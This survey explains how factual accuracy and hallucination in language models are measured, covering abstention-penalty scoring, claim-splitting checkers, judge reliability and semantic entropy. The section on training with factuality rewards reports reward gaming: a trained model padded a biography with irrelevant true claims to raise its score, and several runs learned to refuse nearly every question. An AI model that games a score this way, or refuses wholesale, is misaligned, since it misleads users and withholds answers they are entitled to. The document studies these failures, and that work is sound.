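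The image test handles the same problem with two checks. For each question, a person lists the relevant facts and marks the essential ones. The judge decides whether the response covers the essential facts, and whether it contradicts the list, the image or common knowledge. A response must pass both checks to count as accurate. One description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it gave the color of the artist's name as white instead of black, the color on the list.

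A longer reply is more likely to cover the essential facts but also has more chances to contradict one. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the coverage check 68% of the time and the contradiction check 59% of the time, while GPT-5 passed them 60% and 65% of the time. The share of responses that passed both was similar, at 47% for Gemini and 44% for GPT-5.

### When the grader is wrong

A current model can easily judge whether a reply matches a name or a date. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded SimpleQA replies and disagreed with the model judge on two. Longer replies are much harder to grade. Cheng and colleagues had people repeat the judge's work on the image test. The share of essential facts that the judge found in each response had a rank correlation of only 0.64 with the share that people found.

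For contradictions, the judge's reported macro F1 is 78.2 out of 100. The F1 for one verdict combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of true cases it finds. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for both verdicts, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the other. The judge's F1 was 86.3 for responses without contradictions and 70.1 for responses with them. When it reported a contradiction, people agreed 63% of the time, and it missed 22% of the contradictions people found. The three best models on the image test are within three points of each other, so errors of this size could easily change their order.

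The document test uses two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and averages their results. Each has a macro F1 of about 65. The published rates are detailed enough to work out the counts behind them:

| | Good responses accepted (of 252) | Bad responses caught (of 68) | Share of all responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 252 | 68 | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 | 33 | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 183 | 46 | 64% |

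Gemini's overall figure is close to the human one only because the bad responses it accepted nearly offset the good ones it rejected. It accepted more than half of the bad responses. GPT-5 caught more of them but also rejected over a quarter of the good ones. A model's score on this test therefore depends considerably on the choice of judge.

### Scoring with abstention

Counting right answers treats "I don't know" as no better than a mistake. Suppose model A answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and declines to answer the other 40. A has the higher accuracy, but a reader who trusts every answer will pick up 40 false beliefs from A and only 10 from B. Wei and colleagues describe a score that takes this into account:

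score = right − p × wrong

where p is the penalty for an error and an abstention counts as zero. With a penalty of one point, A scores 20 and B scores 40. B is ahead whenever the penalty is more than a third of a point.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60 | 50 |
| F-score | 60 | 62.5 |
| One point off per error | 20 | 40 |
| Nine points off per error | −300 | −40 |

The penalty p for a wrong answer also determines when a guess is worthwhile. Guessing raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is greater than p / (1 + p). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 90% for a penalty of nine. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so even a wild guess is better than abstaining.

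The F-score was meant to balance the two aims, but Wei and colleagues concede that it always rewards a guess that is more likely right than wrong, even if the user needs much greater certainty. Worse, their formula implies that a guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is above about half the current score. For model B, that threshold is only 31%.

Real models differ in the same way as A and B. On the FACTS memory test, OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 55.7%. But o3 declined to answer only 1.9%, while GPT-5 declined 13.3%. If each wrong answer lost a point, o3 would score about 16 and GPT-5 about 25.

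In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), researchers led by OpenAI's Adam Kalai argued that tests that score only accuracy are part of why models make things up. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) summarize the reasoning in *AA-Omniscience*, most benchmarks reward guessing over abstaining, which reinforces overconfidence during post-training. The remedy is to change how the main benchmarks are scored, since developers compete on them.

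The arithmetic is right, but how much the benchmarks influence models' behavior is less clear. On the FACTS memory test, models declined between 1.4% (Gemini 3 Pro) and 67.6% (GPT-5 mini) of questions. Their developers all faced much the same public benchmarks, so other training choices must matter a great deal. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that guessing is the best strategy under plain accuracy, but still use accuracy as their main score.

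There are also practical objections to penalties. Wei and colleagues call the choice of penalty "somewhat arbitrary", and the right one depends on the use. A wrong drug dose can do serious harm, while a wrong guess at a film title wastes a few seconds. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), in which Artificial Analysis announced a benchmark that penalizes errors, acknowledges that a failed attempt is useful in some work, such as writing new features for a program. A high penalty can also make refusing to answer the best strategy. With nine points off per error, a model that refused every question would outscore both A and B.

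### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built its benchmark around a penalty of one point. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models answer without tools, and the prompt tells them that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer. A judge sorts the replies into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted, and the score is

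100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

A score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first with 4.8, even though it answered 36% of the questions correctly while GPT-5 and Grok 4 each answered 39% correctly. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues point out that every model attempted at least 42% of the questions, and they suggest that a later version could reduce the penalty for a wrong answer to half a point.

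Scores have risen quickly since then. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an accuracy of 67.2% for Claude Fable 5.1 on the original version. The published rates imply a score of about 43, no higher than that of its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, which had an accuracy of 65.4%. The newer model answered more questions correctly but also attempted more that it got wrong, and the two effects canceled out.

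In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the questions. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. It omits questions that had become too easy and the 600 that the company had published, and it corrects some that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower on it, so the results are not comparable with earlier ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, which implies that it answers about 12% of the questions incorrectly.

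The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, at 4%, but a small model, LFM3-1.7B, is next at 8%. A model that knows very little can do well on this measure if it usually declines to answer.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model learns more and makes no new errors. Model B's rate is 20%, because it answered incorrectly on 10 of the 50 questions it did not get right. If B learned the answers to the 40 questions it had declined, it would have 90 right and 10 wrong, and its hallucination rate would rise to 100%, the same as A's. The company's overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucination a weight of 5%, so B would earn 5 + 4 = 9 points from this benchmark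 before learning the 40 answers and 9 + 0 = 9 points afterwards. The net score describes the change much better, since it rises from 40 to 80.

### Stored but not recalled

Leading models have usually learned the facts they get wrong on memory tests. Google researchers Calderon and Yona (2026) found this in *Empty shelves or lost keys?* by giving 13 models ten tasks about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

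Two of the tasks test whether the model has stored the fact. They give the model a context like the one in which the fact appeared in training, and the model has to supply the missing answer. Four others ask for the fact in plain questions with different wordings and in both directions. If the fact is that A is B, one question asks what A is and another asks what B is. The last four are multiple-choice versions. Each model did every task eight times, with and without step-by-step thinking.

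Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts by this measure. They failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts without thinking and 11–12% with it. Thinking let models built for it recover 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly, but only 5–15% of the facts they had not stored. This suggests that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored.

Recall was worst for rare facts and for questions that reversed the usual direction. Models could often pick the right answer to a reversed question from a list even when they could not produce it. Steering in *HACK* also corrected some errors on questions that smaller models could otherwise answer, which similarly suggests that models can store facts they fail to recall.

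The 95–98% figure may be somewhat too high, because an encyclopedia passage can contain enough clues for a good guess. But guessing probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since thinking helped much more with facts that had passed the storage test. A factual accuracy score therefore depends on what the model has learned, how the question is worded, and whether the model can think before answering. A model that abstains may simply have failed to recall the fact that time.

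### What these tests leave out

Scores on these tests don't show how often users should expect errors, because developers pick hard questions so that good models don't all score near 100%. SimpleQA required questions that at least one of four OpenAI models got wrong. Google's memory test includes only questions that five open-weight models all failed. A model that scores 76% on that test would do much better on ordinary trivia. Selection can also favor some models over others. GPT-4o was one of the three models used to pick hard questions for SimpleQA Verified, and its F-score is 3.5 points lower there than on the original SimpleQA.

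The tests also need questions with one settled answer. SimpleQA's rules excluded "where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right. For FACTS, reviewers of the memory questions marked an answer as inaccurate if reliable sources disputed it. A question about who invented the telephone would probably fail both checks, so a high score tells us little about how a model handles a controversy.

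Labels can also become outdated. Wei and colleagues excluded questions whose answers change over time, and FACTS limited its search questions to those whose answers were unlikely to change within five years. These restrictions keep the labels valid for longer, but they exclude prices, office-holders and recent news, which people often ask about. Even a fixed date can become doubtful when a source corrects it.

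Published questions can end up in the training data of later models. Memory tests are meant to ask about facts from the training data, such as those on a Wikipedia page, but a model that has seen a question next to its reference answer can score well without remembering other facts any better. Google keeps about half of the questions private in three of the FACTS tests and has Kaggle, a data-science platform it owns, run the evaluations. When Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1, it found that the average scores of 86 models on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points. If later models do noticeably better on the public questions than on the private ones, leakage is a likely reason.

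Finally, most of these questions can be answered in a few words. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that gives accurate short answers also writes accurate long ones. A long answer may contain dozens of claims, and grading it usually means checking them one by one.

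## Checking long answers claim by claim

A one-page biography can have the right birthplace, the wrong university and an invented prize. Grading the whole page as right or wrong hides this, so the usual method since 2023 has been to split the text into short claims, check each one against evidence and count how many are supported. Even a single sentence is often too long to check as one claim. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the method, found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

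### From a sentence to a score

*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) describes software that splits sentences and repairs the results. The following example is adapted from that paper, except for the last clause: "Einstein published his special theory of relativity in 1905 and received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921, which he richly deserved."

A language model first splits the sentence into three claims: Einstein published special relativity in 1905, he received the prize in 1921, and he deserved it. A search for "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921" doesn't specify who "he" is, so the next step replaces the pronoun with Einstein's name. The claim that he deserved the prize is an opinion and can't be checked against a source, so the software drops it. The software then retrieves evidence for the two remaining claims. An automatic judge decides whether the evidence supports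 each one, and the software adds up the verdicts.

Judging can be difficult even here. Einstein won the prize for 1921, but the Swedish academy did not award it until 1922, so a strict judge would reject the claim that he received it in 1921 and a lenient one would accept it.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and had freelancers check every atomic claim against Wikipedia. A system's FActScore is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the biographies it wrote, excluding refusals. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. All three systems made more errors later in a biography, which a test with short answers would not show.

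Checking one biography by hand cost $4, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version. It estimates a system's overall score with an error of less than 2%, though mistakes on individual claims can cancel out in the average.

FActScore measures precision, so it ignores how much an answer leaves out. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator of 2024, added a target number of supported claims, K, and replaced Wikipedia with Google Search, which made the method usable beyond biographies. VeriScore, introduced by Song, Kim and Iyyer in *VERISCORE* (2024), keeps only claims that evidence could settle. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster successor, quotes VeriScore's definition of a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it.

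| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it checks | All | Those relevant to the question | Those that evidence could settle |
| Restoring context | No separate step | Rewrites claims after splitting | Reads neighboring sentences while splitting |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search | Web search |
| Score | Precision | F1@K | F1@K |

Song and colleagues tested 16 models on several kinds of long answer. A model's score on one kind, such as biographies, did not necessarily predict its score on another, such as answers to open questions.

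These changes also affected how irrelevant claims are scored. The freelancers who graded biographies for FActScore labeled some facts irrelevant, and according to the published figures, these counted against the system. Without them, PerplexityAI would have scored about 85% instead of 71.5%. SAFE has a relevance check, but Song and colleagues argued that it also discards many claims worth checking. VeriScore has no such check, so a true but irrelevant claim earns full credit.

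### The arithmetic of F1@K

If an answer contains T claims and the evidence supports S of them, then

P = S / T

R = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

P is precision. R is a proxy for recall, the share of the content an answer should include that it does include. Nobody has a complete list of what a long answer should include, so the formula uses K in place of that list.

With 25 claims, 18 of them supported, and K = 20, precision is 0.72, recall is 0.90 and F1@K is 0.80. If 5 of the supported claims are irrelevant to the question and the tester removes them, 13 of the remaining 20 claims are supported, so precision, recall and F1@K all equal 0.65.

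When S is at most K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (T + K). Each added claim raises the denominator by 1, and a supported claim also raises the numerator by 2. One more claim therefore raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. The same threshold applies to guessing under SimpleQA's F-score. At a score of 0.80, adding a claim that is 41% likely to be supported raises the expected score. At 0.37, a typical score for a small model writing biographies, 19% is enough.

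Once the number of supported claims (S) reaches K, recall stops rising, but adding a trivially true claim still raises precision. Precision alone would instead reward very short answers, because an answer with one safe claim scores 1. With K = 20, the same answer has an F1@K of only 0.10.

K is partly arbitrary. SAFE bases it on the answer lengths people prefer. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K = 64 and 66.4 with K = 178. According to *Only Say What You Know* (2026), VeriScore sets K to the median number of supported claims across all the models in a comparison, so adding a model can change the other models' scores.

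### Training a model on the score

Developers can use such scores as rewards in training. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five published methods that train models to be more factual. They did not fully reproduce any of the published results.

| Method | What the training rewards | Result of the rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | A higher share of supported claims | Biographies improved by 2.6 points over standard training (published: 5.6), but helpfulness was well below the published level |
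| FactAlign | F1@100, plus correct sentences | The released model gained 2.7 points; a retrained one lost 2.6 |
| KnowRL | Right answers, refusals and supported facts in the reasoning | The released model's SimpleQA score rose as published, but it refused 93% of the questions |
| FactGRPO | Supported claims and relevance | Precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points (published: 21.2) |
| FAITH | Answers that fit what the model seems to know | Average gain of 0.3 points (published: 1.2) |

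Some of these failures provide little evidence about the original methods. The FactGRPO rebuild used about a tenth as much training as the published version, the FactAlign retraining lacked part of the original data mixture, and FLAME's developers had not released their code.

KnowRL's improvement on SimpleQA, by contrast, came from the scoring, which measured accuracy only on attempted questions. On 500 questions, the number of right answers fell from nine to two, but the model attempted so few that its accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%.

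Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B separately with each of the five methods. They tested the resulting models on two sets of short questions and, with VeriScore, on 495 requests for biographies and 253 other requests for factual information. No method was significantly better overall than the original model. FactGRPO had one small but statistically significant gain, 0.017 in F1@K on biographies after the removal of irrelevant claims. That gain was no longer significant when K rose from 20 to 23. Each method had only one training run on one small model, so larger models or longer training might give better results.

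The rewards also show what a model can gain by gaming a score. The main term of FactGRPO's reward is

S / (1 + T)

which rises with every supported claim, whatever the claim is about. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model trained this way replied that it had no information on him. It went on to explain that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named some famous ones. This earned 0.93 on a term that can never quite reach 1. That run had left out the part of the reward meant for relevance, but restoring it made no measurable difference, because it could add at most 0.1.

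Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4–7 points on biographies and by 11–15 on the other requests, for all the models that wrote long answers. The untrained model also padded its answers. On biographies, the filter removed about 12% of the untrained model's supported claims and 11% of the FactGRPO model's. The experiment therefore shows that padding raises the reward, but it gives little evidence that this short training run produced more padding.

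FAITH went to the other extreme, with its average biography shrinking from 274 words to 3. Amatya and colleagues attribute this mainly to an earlier training stage that used short reference answers, and the later reward did not reverse it. The problem did not show in FAITH's precision on biographies, which was the highest of all the models at 0.37, even though its answers averaged only 0.4 supported claims. Its F1@K was about 0.04. On the other requests, most of its answers contained no claims and were counted as zero. Leaving them out would have raised its precision from 10% to 78%.

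A reward can also teach a model to refuse. KnowRL gives 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If the chance of being right is p, an attempt scores 3p − 1 on average, so refusing scores higher whenever p is below two thirds. In four of the rebuilt runs, the model ended up refusing at least 97% of the time. A fifth run, with a preliminary training stage and a lower learning rate, avoided this.

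### How much depends on the tester

Three choices by the tester changed the scores more than any training method improved them. The choice of evidence had the largest effect. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the untrained model's precision fell from 35% to 14%, and two methods that had ranked below the untrained model moved above it.

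The article's narrow scope probably explains much of this, since a fact about an actor may appear on a film's page but not on the actor's own. *FactAlign* (2024) searched all of Wikipedia instead of Google, and its counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones.

Raising K from 5 to 29 lowered the untrained model's F1@K on biographies from 0.44 to 0.33, although the answers were the same. At K = 20, the scores of the best and worst models that wrote long answers differed by only 0.05.

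The choice of judge mattered most on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that invite popular misconceptions. Replacing GPT-4o with an open-weight judge changed up to a third of a model's grades and raised the untrained model's accuracy from 42% to 47%. That increase is larger than the 2 points the best training method had added. But FactGRPO and FAITH, which lowered accuracy by about 18 and 25 points under GPT-4o, were far behind under the other judge too.

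Even with every setting fixed, two runs of VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of the answers. Two of the researchers labeled 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's verdicts, and they agreed on 78% of them. Where they agreed, 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted were supported, but only 65% of those it had rejected were unsupported. VeriScore therefore probably makes models look less accurate than they are. At those rates, a measured precision of 35% would correspond to an actual precision of about 57%. This estimate is rough because it leaves out the claims the two researchers disagreed on, and because the sample contained more irrelevant claims than ordinary answers do.

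The relevance filter was also too strict. The researchers agreed with only 55% of its "irrelevant" labels, so the drops of 4–15 points are upper limits.

### Claims of the wrong size

Splitting an answer into claims that are too small wastes effort and can inflate its score. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) gives "12 Feb. 2025 is a date" as an example of what FActScore's splitting instructions can produce. Amatya and colleagues found similar problems with VeriScore. Its supported claims included bare song titles, and it counted "was a community leader" twice because one copy had "an community leader".

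Checkers miss more errors when the claims they check are too large. Magomere and colleagues tested an earlier system, DyDecomp, that barely split most answers. On long chatbot answers, it recognized 94% of the supported ones but only 8% of the unsupported ones. The researchers suggest that a search for a long passage is less likely to find the one source that contradicts a detail in it.

A large claim can also fail because of a single detail. The example in *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) is "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." VeriScore treats this as one claim, so a wrong year makes the whole claim false. But splitting off the year and the exclusion would leave "France has a population of 64.5 million", which might be false even if the full claim is true.

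TriQua keeps the statement together but scores its parts. The core is a subject, a relation and an object (France, has population of, 64.5 million), and the year and the exclusion are qualifiers attached to it. The judge gets the whole statement and marks any part that is wrong. The core counts as one unit and so does each qualifier, so if only the year is wrong, the statement scores 2 out of 3 instead of 0 out of 1.

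Liu and colleagues compared TriQua and VeriScore scores with human grades for 157 ChatGPT biographies. TriQua's average error was 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.090 for VeriScore. When other models did the splitting and judging, TriQua's error was 4–10% smaller than VeriScore's. The comparison may favor TriQua, because the human grades also come from counting small units. When Liu and colleagues scored each TriQua statement as a whole, the advantage disappeared.

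Magomere and colleagues instead trained a model to be better at splitting text into claims. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on examples from a model 50 times its size. Further training rewarded it for using the correct output format, producing claims that met a quality checklist, and producing claims that led a separate checking model to the right verdict. Its average macro F1 across six test settings was 71.8, compared with 71.1 for the larger model, 69.8 for VeriScore's splitting instructions and 65.5 for FActScore's.

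The checklist was necessary. When the reward covered only format and correct verdicts, and the splitter had not learned from examples first, it produced fewer, larger claims. It had adapted to the checking model's behavior, so it did better than the untrained model on answers like those in its training but worse on a different test set.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids splitting sentences where it can. It lists the people, things and dates in a sentence and links those that the sentence connects. If the links join all of them into one group and no two are more than three links apart, the judge checks the sentence whole. Otherwise, the judge checks each link separately. If the evidence neither supports nor refutes a link, the software rewrites that part as a claim and searches again.

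With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, ElementCheck made 26 model calls per answer, compared with 45 for VeriScore and 125 for SAFE. Wang and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on each type of verdict. ElementCheck and VeriScore scored about the same at separating supported sentences from the rest, with 73.8% and 74.4% on 2,468 sentences that both methods covered. When the test also required telling refuted sentences from those without enough evidence, ElementCheck scored 57.1% and VeriScore 51.8%. SAFE averaged 53.5% on the simpler test across the study's datasets, where guessing gives 50%.

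It may be better to check short claims whole than to split them. When Liu and colleagues tested this on claims that came with their evidence, checking each claim whole gave an F1 of 86.2, compared with 85.9 for TriQua, which splits claims. With a smaller model, the scores were 87.6 and 83.5. One reason splitting does worse is that a split claim passes only if every part does. If the judge correctly accepts each true part 95% of the time, independently, a true claim with five parts passes only 77% of the time. Splitting might still help when the software has to find the evidence itself, which this test did not cover.

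### Missing evidence and misleading combinations

A claim can be unsupported without being false. Min and colleagues looked at 30 claims by PerplexityAI that their graders had marked unsupported. In 13 cases, a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. Another seven claims counted as errors because the relevant pages did not mention something they should have mentioned if it were true, such as a role in a film. Of the rest, five were subjective, often copied from Wikipedia itself, three were mistakes by the graders, one was irrelevant, and one involved a point on which Wikipedia contradicted itself.

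The evidence used to check claims can also go out of date. Amatya and colleagues used a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, which cannot confirm a true claim about an event in 2025. Live search avoids that problem, but it can return an old page that lists a former chief executive as the current one, and its results may be different next month. *HalluLens* recommends live search for checking whether claims are currently true, and a fixed set of sources for checking whether a model departs from its training data.

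Checking claims separately also misses what they imply together. If an answer says that a new mayor took office in March and that a bridge collapsed in April, both claims may be true, but readers may wrongly blame the mayor for the collapse. The answer would then mislead them and still have perfect precision. Keeping sentences whole helps only if the implication lies within one sentence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ElementCheck only partly handles causal inferences and evidence spread over several paragraphs.

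Counting claims equally can also hide a serious error. An answer about a medicine with 19 correct claims and a dose ten times too high has a precision of 0.95. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) tested whether measures detect such failures by removing or falsifying the key information in otherwise normal answers. One measure, NuggetRecall, scores how many important pieces of information an answer contains. Its scores for the normal and damaged answers were within 6% of each other for open-ended questions and within 9% for questions with a single answer. Measures that judged the response as a whole detected the damage best.

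### Corrupting correct answers on purpose

One way to test a metric is to add known errors to a correct answer and see whether the score falls. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, did this with 100 questions from Google searches and their reference answers. A language model reworded each answer without changing the facts, then produced four versions with progressively more errors. For a question about American independence, the first of these versions moves the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, 1776, and the second also changes the year to 1781.

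The researchers scored all 500 answers in two ways. Some language models graded each answer as a whole against the reference. Other methods, including the widely used tool RAGAS, split the answer into claims and compared them with the reference. Kendall's tau measures how closely the scores track the number of errors. It is the share of pairs in which the score rises with more errors minus the share in which it falls, so −1 means the score falls with every added error.

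The claim-based methods reached −0.94 to −0.96, and the judges −0.70 to −0.86. The fairest comparison is between two methods that both used Llama 3.3 70B. Using it to judge whole answers gave −0.86, while using it only to split the text and leaving the comparison to a small entailment model gave −0.94. If there are no ties, these values mean that 93% and 97% of pairs were in the right order. The RAGAS score fell from 1 to about 0.2, close to the share of facts that the most corrupted answers kept.

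This is good evidence that claim-based methods can count errors, but the experiments favored them by always providing the reference answer, so retrieval could not fail. The judges were open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the experiments date from 2025, so stronger judges might do better. Two people compared the corrupted answers with versions written by an expert and usually had no clear preference, but they agreed with each other little more than would be expected by chance.

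Adding errors to an answer also doesn't always make it less useful. The question in the independence example was whom the United States won its independence from. The first three corrupted versions keep the statement that the colonies were no longer under British rule, and only the last changes "British" to "Spanish". A reader who wanted only that fact would learn it from a version with several wrong dates, so a judge could reasonably give that version a high grade.

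*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) tested whether scores stay the same when summaries are reworded without changing their facts, and every metric's scores changed to some degree. AlignScore, which had come close to human labels on short answers, gave sharply lower scores when the researchers paraphrased or condensed summaries of legal texts. Gharsallah and colleagues did not test the effect of rewording, but they cite earlier work in which adding empty phrases such as "the document discusses" raised the scores from AlignScore and another specialized checker. Scores from general language models acting as judges were harder to inflate this way.

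## Disagreement between answers as a sign of error

Checking a claim requires a source that covers it, and for many questions none is available. An easier test is to ask the model the same question several times. If it names a different university every time someone asks where a certain chemist studied, its answers are probably guesses. Comparing two models can also reveal errors, because when they disagree on a question with only one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Both tests are label-free, meaning that they don't need a reference answer.

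### Asking one model again

The simplest way to measure disagreement is to count how many answers match. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this method to make models more accurate. A model works through a problem step by step several times, with some randomness, and the software keeps the most common final answer. This did better than a single solution on all four models in the paper. The share of solutions that reach the most common answer also serves as a measure of confidence. If 6 of 10 solutions reach it, self-consistency is 0.6.

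Counting identical answers works for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but in free text "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" would count as three answers. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning before counting them. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) reports the best-known test of this method.

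The model first answers the question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. An entailment model then checks whether pairs of answers imply each other, given the question. If both directions hold, the answers belong in the same group. The software compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. It then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescales the totals to sum to 1, and computes

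semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) × log P(group)

If the model's probabilities are not available, the share of answers in each group can replace them. For ten answers split 6, 3 and 1, the result in nats (the unit for natural logarithms) is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. A split of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 has the same self-consistency as 6, 3 and 1, but its entropy is higher, at 1.23, because the four minority answers all differ.

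### The *Nature* study

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a new random seed can change them. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics. Each test set had 400 questions, and the models answered in a sentence without any documents to consult. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, the AUROCs were:

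| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with solved examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

The averages for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) improved with model size, so its disadvantage might be smaller for today's much larger models. The version of semantic entropy that counts answers instead of using their probabilities did about as well as the full version, so the method is also useful to customers of companies that withhold probabilities.

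Grouping can go wrong when answers differ in detail. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year, but the year doesn't imply the full date, so the software put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes kernel language entropy, which gives partial credit in such cases. It replaces the groups with a network in which the link between two answers has a weight of 0, 1 or 2, depending on whether neither answer implies the other, only one does, or both do.

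A more serious limitation is that semantic entropy cannot detect a mistake the model makes every time. Farquhar said this in the University of Oxford's (2024) announcement of the study, adding that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic. Some of the confident errors that Simhi and colleagues found also had low semantic entropy.

Sampling can also reveal uncertainty that token probabilities don't show. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters answered a multiple-choice question with "D" and had a token entropy of zero. Five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, for a semantic entropy of 1.33 nats. That was above the cut-off, so the software sent the question to a larger model, which correctly answered "B". But if "D" had a probability above 0.999, five ordinary samples would almost certainly all have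 been "D". The samples were probably drawn with a more random setting, and a cut-off chosen under one setting may not suit another.

### Scoring the answer instead of the question

Semantic entropy measures the spread of answers to a question, so it doesn't depend on which answer the user sees. If ten answers split into groups of 6, 3 and 1, it is 0.90 whether the user sees an answer from the group of six or the outlier. Dissimilarity, a related measure, compares the displayed answer with the samples. If answers count as either the same or different, dissimilarity is 0.4 for an answer from the group of six and 0.9 for the outlier.

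In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) compared the two on six sets of short questions. Dissimilarity had the higher prediction rejection ratio for five of six models. Semantic entropy, which requires repeated answers, did worse than plain perplexity for all three pretrained models but better for their instruction-tuned versions. One likely reason is that post-training makes token probabilities less informative.

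The paper mainly proposes changing how the software collects answers. When answers are two to four tokens long, 30–50% of random samples repeat an earlier one, which wastes computation. Five samples are also too few for a reliable count. In the paper's example, a model outputs "Michael Jackson" as the singer of "Thriller", but only two of five samples agree, which suggests a confidence of 0.4, whereas the model's probabilities for "Michael Jackson" and "M. Jackson" add up to 0.58.

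Beam search instead returns distinct answers together with their probabilities. Fadeeva and colleagues weight each answer by its share of the total:

dissimilarity = Σ wᵢ × (1 − similarity of answer i to the displayed answer)

wᵢ = pᵢ / Σ pⱼ

They prove that with M answers, this estimate has a smaller expected error than random sampling whenever the beam contains more than 1 − 1/(2√M) of the model's total probability. For ten answers, the threshold is 84%. Only 23% of the trivia answers they checked reached it, but the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, and beam search usually helped anyway.

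The gains were small. Beam search raised the prediction rejection ratio of dissimilarity by 0.001 to 0.046, depending on the model, while the reported margins of error were around 0.02 to 0.07. However, across five measures and six models, it did not lower any of the 30 average scores. The benefit disappeared for answers of about seven tokens or more, where random samples seldom repeat. The method also needs the model's probabilities, so it is mainly useful for short answers from open-weight models.

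### Finding the doubtful claims in a long answer

Two accurate biographies of the same person almost never match as a whole, so they have to be compared in smaller pieces. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) samples more passages from the same model and checks whether they agree with each sentence of the original. According to the survey *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024), the comparison can use shared word sequences, similarity of word meanings, questions about the text, an entailment model, or a prompt to a language model. The prompt worked best in tests on 238 GPT-3 passages, mostly about people, but it required a lot of computation.

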